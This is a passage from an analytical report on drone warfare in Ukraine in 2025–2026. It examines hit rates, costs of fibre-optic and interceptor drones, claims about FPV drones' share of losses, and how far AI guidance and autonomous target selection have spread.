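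Neither source covers 2026, by which time fibre-optic control and guidance software had spread. Ukraine's defence ministry has more recent data. Since March 2026 it has ranked drone models by battlefield results before deciding which to buy, so it could probably calculate a hit rate for each.

Ukraine's published totals allow only a rough comparison. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *36th Ramstein-format meeting* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Russian troops a month are "eliminated" in the drone kill zone. Ukraine reported nearly 357,000 unmanned missions for April, or about 12 for each soldier. This is not a hit rate, because the missions included reconnaissance flights and many strikes were aimed at vehicles or buildings.

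Long-range drones have a much lower hit rate against defended targets. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI study based on interviews with Ukrainian officers. At a 10% hit rate, a hit costs about $500,000 with a $50,000 drone, or $2.7 million with a $270,000 one. Ukraine often targets undefended sites instead, especially those with flammable materials, where damage from a few drones can spread.

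### Do FPV drones cause 60% of Russian losses?

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine stated in January 2026 that FPV drones inflict 60% of the Russian army's losses. It did not define "losses", which could mean soldiers killed, soldiers killed or wounded, or equipment as well. Similar percentages have been cited for both equipment and casualties. Watling and Reynolds attributed 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to tactical drones. Jajcay cites the same range for casualties and considers it broadly accurate, but notes that it covers all kinds of drones.

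The council may therefore have applied to FPV drones alone a figure that originally covered all drones. Its figure could still be right. In 2026 the Kyiv Independent reported that small explosive-carrying drones caused around 80% of battlefield casualties. If that is correct, FPV drones could account for 60% of casualties, and drones that drop munitions for most of the rest of that 80%.

Armies' loss records probably overstate the share caused by drones. An FPV drone transmits video until impact, and a reconnaissance drone often films the result, whereas a mine or an artillery shell usually leaves no video. Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed strikes under the ePoints scheme, which gives them a reason to document every hit and to claim shared ones.

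Many losses have more than one cause. If a mine breaks a tank's track and an FPV drone then burns the tank out, a count based on the last weapon attributes the loss to the drone alone, even though the drone might have missed the tank if it had still been moving. Such cases seem to be common, since the vast majority of sorties by Jajcay's team were against targets that another weapon had already hit, usually a mortar or a munition dropped by a drone. The second strike is still useful, because crews can recover and repair a damaged tank, but it doesn't show that FPV drones could have caused the same losses alone.

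In the podcast discussion *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a RUSI analyst credited Ukraine's improved defence partly to better use of drones, but much more to the way its forces now combine drones with infantry and artillery. The evidence supports the view that drones of all types, taken together, are involved in most Russian casualties, but the 60% figure for FPV drones alone is much less certain.

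### When fibre is worth its price

Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency received 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, about 16% of the FPV drones it supplied that year. By April 2026 it had received additional fibre-optic drones equal to over 92% of the 2025 total, Censor.NET reports in *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones* (2026). That is at least 86,000 a month, up from an average of 31,000 a month in 2025.

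Fibre prices rose sharply during the same months. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian soldier, Dimko Zhluktenko, who said in May that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from $300 to as much as $2,500, more than eightfold. Other sources give smaller increases. The defence ministry said that prices had risen and fluctuated by a factor of two to six. In Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* (2026), the drone manufacturer Oleksiy Babenko described a rise from $4–5 a kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30. Zhluktenko may have been quoting an unusually expensive purchase, and the price of a finished spool covers winding as well as fibre.

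Suppose a radio-controlled drone costs $500 and hits 20% of the time, so a hit costs $2,500. A fibre-optic version has the same cost per hit if its price divided by its hit rate is also $2,500. The assumption in the table is that the spool is the only extra cost.

| Spool | Price of spool | Price of drone with spool | Hit rate needed to match radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km at $20 a kilometre | $200 | $700 | 28% |
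| 50 km at the old price | $300 | $800 | 32% |
| 35 km at $20 a kilometre | $700 | $1,200 | 48% |
| 50 km at the new price | $2,500 | $3,000 | 120%, which is impossible |

The assumption understates the cost of fibre-optic drones, which also need a bigger battery and other parts. Jajcay wrote in 2025 that a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, which would raise the hit rate needed to match radio's cost per hit to 40%. The required rate also rises with the hit rate of radio-controlled drones. If they hit 43% of the time, as those of Jajcay's team did, a fibre-optic drone with the old 50 km spool would need to hit 69% of the time, and the 35 km version could not match radio even if every drone hit.

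But the 20% is an average, and armies buy fibre-optic drones for places where radio does much worse. Jajcay found that FPV flights became "effectively impossible" when Russian jammers were on. If jamming cut the radio hit rate to 5%, a hit would cost $10,000, and even a $3,000 fibre-optic drone would be cheaper per hit if it hit more than 30% of the time. Where jamming or a hill keeps radio drones from reaching the target at all, they have no cost per hit to compare. A fibre-optic drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours until a vehicle passes. And a drone with a 50 km spool can fly far beyond the 10 km or so at which Jajcay's team usually worked, so it competes mainly with other medium-range weapons.

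One alternative to a fibre-optic drone is a drone with a Starlink satellite terminal. Babenko said the terminal cost about 18,000 hryvnias (roughly $410), compared with $700 for 35 km of bare fibre. Roy Gardiner, an analyst quoted by 404 Media, said Russia could not practically jam the Starlink link. Zhluktenko said soldiers were already using fibre less than before. The defence ministry still wants fibre-optic drones, and since late March it has let suppliers adjust their contract prices to the cost of fibre. Some suppliers had been filling fixed-price orders at a loss.

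AI data centres have contributed to the price rise because they use large amounts of fibre to connect their servers. The American manufacturer Corning signed a $6 billion cable deal with Meta, and its chief executive expects the largest data-centre companies to become its biggest customers. The war has also increased demand. The Insider's *Russian imports of optical fiber used to control drones jumped tenfold* (2026) cites a Chinese analyst's estimate that Russia used 60 million km in 2025, or 10.5% of world output, up from at most 1% in earlier years. Ukrainian drones halted Russia's only optical-fibre plant that spring, which forced Russia to buy from the same Chinese suppliers as Ukraine.

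Drones probably did not use all of that fibre. The Insider reports that Russia was building about 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month in April 2025. At that rate, 60 million km would be 100 km per drone, twice the length of the longest known spools. Either Russian drone output grew several-fold later in the year, or much of the fibre went into ordinary telecommunications.

### Cheap drones against expensive targets

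The cost-exchange ratio compares the value of what a weapon destroys with the cost of destroying it, and a single success can make it look enormous. Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, reports a kill claimed by the drone's manufacturer, SkyFall, and confirmed by the commander of Ukraine's unmanned forces. The ratio is 47,500 to 1, but it leaves out every drone that missed a helicopter. Germany has paid for 50,000 of SkyFall's drones. At $400 each, they would cost $20 million, so one Mi-28 is worth nearly as much as the whole batch, which is still a very good return after allowing for the misses.

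The drones that Ukraine's air defences target are also cheap. Powers reported that the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that buys interceptor drones, put their cost at under $2,000 each. If a Geran costs $30,000 to $50,000, as Zarubin estimated, a successful interception destroys a drone worth at least 15 to 25 times as much as the interceptor. Zarubin contrasted this with using a $12 million missile, which would destroy less than half a cent's worth of drone per dollar spent. His missile price looks high, since US budget documents give a price closer to $4 million for the newest Patriot interceptor, but even then the figure is only about one cent per dollar.

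These ratios leave out the trained crew and the radar or other sensor that an interceptor drone needs, as well as the launches that fail. The price of the Geran is also a poor measure of what the defender gains. A successful interception saves whatever the Geran would have hit, so firing a $4 million missile can make sense if it protects a power station.

The ratio is still useful for choosing between weapons. If an interceptor drone and a missile are equally likely to stop a Geran, the cheaper one leaves more money for the next attack. With a $30,000 Geran and a $2,000 interceptor, the costs the ratio leaves out, such as crews, sensors and failed launches, could add as much as $28,000 to each interception before the defender spent more than the attacker. Defenders may also run out of missiles before they run out of money. Zarubin said that the United States and Gulf countries reportedly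 fired around 800 Patriot missiles in the first five days of war in the Gulf in 2026, while American factories make roughly 600 a year.

The argument for cheap interceptors is weaker if they often miss, as they do against jet-powered drones. In September 2026 Zelensky said that Ukraine was intercepting over 90% of conventional Gerans but only about 55% of jet-powered ones, according to Fratsyvir. Both rates cover all air defences, not just interceptor drones. The first is higher than the rates for all Russian drones the previous winter, which the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calculated from Ukrainian Air Force reports as 84% in November 2025 and 81% in December. Ukraine's defences may have improved since then, but the rate can change quickly. The share of Russian drones reaching their targets rose from 5% in the first quarter of 2025 to about 15% in the second,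 according to the Financial Times, cited in *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* (Petriv, 2025).

Cost per hit helps explain why Russia is switching to jets. If 10% of propeller-driven Gerans get through, Russia spends $300,000 to $500,000 for each one that does. Jets get through 45% of the time, so they are cheaper per hit if each costs less than 4.5 times as much as a propeller-driven Geran, or about $135,000 to $225,000. Their actual price is uncertain. Russia's planned $12 billion for 2027 works out to $250,000 per jet at the 4,000 a month that HUR reported, but the budget also covers loitering munitions and probably more jets than that, so the true price should be lower. For now, Ukraine also needs more expensive defences. In September it asked its partners for air-to-air and shoulder-fired missiles, partly as a stopgap against the jets.

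## How far the drones are automated and what that implies

Most attack drones in Ukraine still need a person to choose the target, but software now steers many of them over the last few hundred metres. Neither Ukraine nor Russia has published the share of its drones that carry such software. Russia has also used a small number of drones that apparently chose their own targets, and one of them killed three people in July 2026. Mass production could spread that ability quickly once it works reliably, but production figures don't indicate when it will.

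### Four functions

Reports about "AI drones" often mix up functions that leave a person very different amounts of control. Ukrainian sources call almost any unmanned system with basic navigation or targeting software "autonomous", according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an interview-based study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

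| Function | What the software does | What a person still does | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a lock | Steers the drone to a target in view | Finds and selects the target | Common on FPV drones |
| Navigating without satellites | Works out the drone's position from images of the ground | Sets the route and destination | In use on both sides |
| Recognising targets | Marks likely vehicles, guns or soldiers in the video | Confirms or rejects them | In use, but unreliable in clutter |
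| Choosing and attacking | Picks a target and strikes it | Sets the area and the types of target beforehand | Trials and a few Russian attacks |

Terminal guidance takes over once a pilot has flown close enough to see a target and marked it on the screen. The software tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the pilot loses the picture, but the drone can continue because its camera and computer are on board.

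The software cannot help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint in 2024 that Russia had made this more likely by placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets. A lock can also fail, because simple programs follow a patch of pixels, which a shadow or a line of trees can disrupt. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve into a pile of debris.

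American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by camera in the 1980s, comparing the ground below with stored images, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons. The control unit that does this in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg, but a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. Such a computer costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia uses its own version, the Susanin module, on the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya, a light attack drone. Kryzhanivska reported in October that Ukraine may have to darken its roads if Russia starts using the module widely at night, because it needs a visible view of the ground.

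Target recognition is less mature. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in drone video, but does not say how often the software marks something that is not a target. Avengers analyses video streamed to the army's command system, whereas a drone that has lost its link has only its own small computer. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The German company Lancelot Systems told the same outlet that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, but a model's certainty does not measure how often it is right.

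Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that software could distinguish a tank from a human but not a soldier from a civilian, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Ukraine had 228 years of drone footage for training by 2024, according to Forces News, but Bondar noted that most of it came from cheap analogue cameras.

### How many drones carry the software

Ukraine's defence ministry counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones. These figures don't measure how many drones carry the software, since any one system could be on a dozen drones or a hundred thousand. The ministry aims to put such software on every front-line drone, which implies that many still lack it.

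The clearest figure for the share of drones equipped with AI is from 2024, when Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that CSIS says the country built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale. But later that year the Kyiv Independent described lock-on software as "fairly standard issue" for FPV drones. In July 2026 Axe wrote in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI targeting had spread widely among Ukrainian FPV drones from 2025 and among mid-range strike drones from 2026.

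Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "AI". The institute used the term mainly for drones that can select targets by themselves, and treated lock-on software as a simpler technology that still depends on a person. By that standard, its conclusion still holds for most drones. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) likewise found in March that military AI was still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person approves each attack.

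But the technology has improved. In May 2025 a manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War called machine vision "raw" and said it struggled with moving targets. Four months later the drone maker Vyriy made a guidance module standard on one of its most widely used FPV models. Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* that Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the module's developer, The Fourth Law, predicted that most front-line drones would have similar systems within six to nine months, by June 2026 at the latest. No published count shows whether they did.

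Axe overstates the case in writing that terminal guidance "largely solved" the problem of jamming. In early 2026 Ukraine's procurement agency was still receiving fibre-optic drones at nearly three times the 2025 rate, despite the steep rise in fibre prices. It would have had little reason to buy so many if the army already had a cheap and reliable remedy for jamming.

### What the software adds to the hit rate

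Drawing on interviews, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including software that guides the final approach, raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian forces generally expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", a looser standard than a direct hit on a vehicle's engine or an open hatch. CSIS also says that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine, but this follows from the same percentages and is not separate evidence.

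Azhnyuk makes similar claims for The Fourth Law's module. He told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed an increase from 20% to 80%, and he told Litnarovych that the module made strikes two to four times more effective. Azhnyuk sells the module, and neither outlet reports an independent test.

Gains that large are possible only for crews that start from a low hit rate. Jajcay's team, which hit with 43% of sorties, could not have improved fourfold. It lost 31% of its drones to Russian jamming and about 6% to other interference. If software had guided all of those drones to their targets, the hit rate would have reached 80%. The real gain would have been smaller, since some drones must have lost their link before the pilot could mark a target. Software can also correct pilots' mistakes, but it cannot prevent a charge from failing to explode.

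A small rise in the hit rate would pay for the module. Vyriy's drone costs $448 with the module, which Azhnyuk says adds 10% to the price. If the drone previously hit 20% of the time, the hit rate needs to rise only to 22% to keep the cost per hit the same. At 40%, a hit would cost about $1,100 instead of $2,000. The module may add more than 10%, since RBC-Ukraine puts its price at $50 to $100. Adding $100 to a $400 drone would raise the break-even hit rate to 25%, still far below the 48% needed to break even with a 35 km spool of fibre.

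The software also shortens training. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual FPV flying takes many hours of practice. This may matter as much as the hit rate to an army short of skilled pilots.

### AI-assisted interceptors

Automation is promising for interceptor drones because their targets move fast and a short video delay can cause a miss. An aircraft against the sky should also be easier to pick out than a vehicle among trees. In 2025 Azhnyuk, whose other company was testing interceptors, said most Ukrainian models still lacked AI, unlike Merops, an interceptor made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company. By 2026 both countries had interceptors that could lock onto a target and pursue it, according to Euromaidan Press. More than 100 Ukrainian companies now train AI models on a defence ministry platform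 that focuses on aerial targets.

Ukraine has quickly become better at shooting down jet-powered Gerans. In December Mykhailo Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, put the interception rate at 80% (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones*). Zelensky had put it at about 55% in September. If the new figure is right, a jet-powered Geran must cost less than about twice as much as a propeller-driven one to be cheaper per hit. Under the September figure, the limit was 4.5 times as much.

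Better software may have contributed, but the rate covers all air defences, including missiles and aircraft. Some of those defences depend heavily on communications. In November Kryzhanivska reported that new limits on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, had disrupted helicopter crews and jet interceptors hunting Russian drones. All missions using the service reportedly failed after three days of restrictions.

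### Russian drones that choose their own targets

By May 2025, Russia was testing drones that could select targets. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described groups of two to six that navigated by terrain, chose a target and struck without an operator's approval. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, or at most 1,500 a month, which is under 1% of the roughly 200,000 drones it built monthly.

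The best-documented attack took place on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the New York Times based its account on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined the wreckage. An operator had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the station and find a propane tank there by itself. It failed to get round a building and blew up short of its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

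The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. That alone does not prove that they chose targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either. The stronger evidence comes from Ukrainian investigators, who say that unencrypted code listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but only the Ukrainian side has described the code.

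Whether this attack was "fully autonomous" depends on the definition. A person chose the petrol station, and the software selected the object within it. The US military's definition, which CSIS quotes, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Molniya would meet that definition, although it did not search the city for a target.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on targets, but Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The ministry may be describing only the weapons in regular service.

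On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with jet-powered drones that used autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія випустила по Києву 29 реактивних дронів за п'ять годин* reports that Russia launched 29 in five hours of daylight. "Autonomous guidance" could mean only that the drones navigated without satellites, but the Financial Times, cited in *Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, reported that Russia was increasingly using automatic target detection over Kyiv to get round jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, told the newspaper that a jammed drone either keeps searching until it runs out of fuel or strikes wherever it is. Jamming can therefore protect the intended target and still leave the rest of the city in danger. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) quotes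 Beskrestnov as saying that jamming cannot bring these drones down or redirect them.

The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a testing range, since daylight suits the drones' cameras and residents' videos show where they hit. Kryzhanivska cites his count of 60 to 65 jets sent against the city in daylight over two days. Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv's air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026) explains the daytime waves that began in late August more simply, as a way to exhaust the defenders and bring normal life to a halt. Russia could be doing both, but the timing alone does not show that it is testing AI.

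### From mass production to autonomous warfare

These developments seem to support an argument that mass production has brought autonomous warfare close:

1. Ukraine and Russia already build millions of airframes a year.
2. Guidance software is cheap to add.
3. Jamming and a shortage of pilots reward armies that add it.
4. Autonomous weapons can therefore spread as fast as factories can build drones.

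McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting". Molfar and AIN go further, arguing that drones are cheap and numerous enough for an army to do without human control even if its software is wrong 25% of the time.

The airframes exist, and armies use them up so fast that they have little need to refit old ones, so a factory that adds an automation module can change what reaches the front within months. But manufacturers often have to replace analogue cameras with digital ones, and fitting one Ukrainian company's kit to a new model can take up to a month. Access to Chinese parts is another constraint, since CSIS reports that China has banned sales of key components to Ukraine. The high price of fibre limits the supply of fibre-optic drones, but it also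 makes software a more attractive alternative.

The cost of automating a drone depends on the function. A module that keeps a drone locked on a target costs $50 to $100, but the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs several hundred dollars, about as much as a whole FPV drone. The same computer would add around 1% to the price of a Geran. Software that chooses targets is therefore likely to spread first among larger drones, which both countries build in far smaller numbers than FPVs.

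Jamming and the shortage of pilots are strong incentives to automate drones, but much of the automation they encourage is lock-on and navigation software, which leaves the choice of target to a person. Russia's plans also suggest that it expects to need many more people. It planned to expand its drone troops from 101,000 to 165,500 in 2026, an increase of 64%. Based on Ukraine's figures for Russian FPV drones, Russia would then have about 44 drones a year for each member of its drone troops, compared with 40 in 2025. If Russia expected software to replace operators soon, that number should rise much faster. The comparison is rough, because drone troops include technicians and reconnaissance crews, and both drone figures are uncertain.

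The conclusion also depends on the software being reliable enough to work without supervision. Molfar and AIN are right that using more drones can make up for a 25% error rate if an error is just a miss. If four drones each have a 75% chance of success and fail independently, at least one will succeed more than 99% of the time. But drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a disguise that fools one may fool them all. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, Russia changed the look of its aircraft with paint and tyres to confuse image recognition.

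Using more drones makes matters worse if an error means hitting the wrong target. A thousand drones with a 25% error rate could make 250 wrong strikes. An army attacking a city may accept that, but an army whose drones fly over its own soldiers has good reason not to. Ukraine also has reason to keep people in charge of its long-range strikes, because the drones pass over Russian cities.

If target recognition becomes reliable on a cheap computer, existing factories could put it on a large share of new drones within months, and software updates could add it to drones already in stock even sooner. A developer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. The developer expected its use to increase over the following 18 months.

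### What a forecaster can infer from production growth

Ukraine's drone output has roughly doubled every year since 2023, which shows how fast an industry can expand production of a simple weapon in wartime. Conditions were unusually favourable because manufacturers could buy commercial parts from China and the army wanted more drones than they could make. Production might grow more slowly in a country without access to those parts, or for a weapon that needs specialised factories.

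Growth in drone production is a poor guide to how capable or independent the drones are, because production totals count a drone flown by hand the same as one that finds its own target. The number of automated drones can also grow at a very different rate from total output. If only a tenth of the 7 million drones Ukraine planned for 2026 carried guidance software, that would be 70 times the 10,000 such drones it began buying in 2024, while total output would have only about tripled. A forecast based on total output would have missed most of that change. Forecasters could also overestimate autonomy if they took the spread of lock-on software as a sign that drones would soon choose their own targets, because following a marked vehicle is much easier than deciding what to attack.
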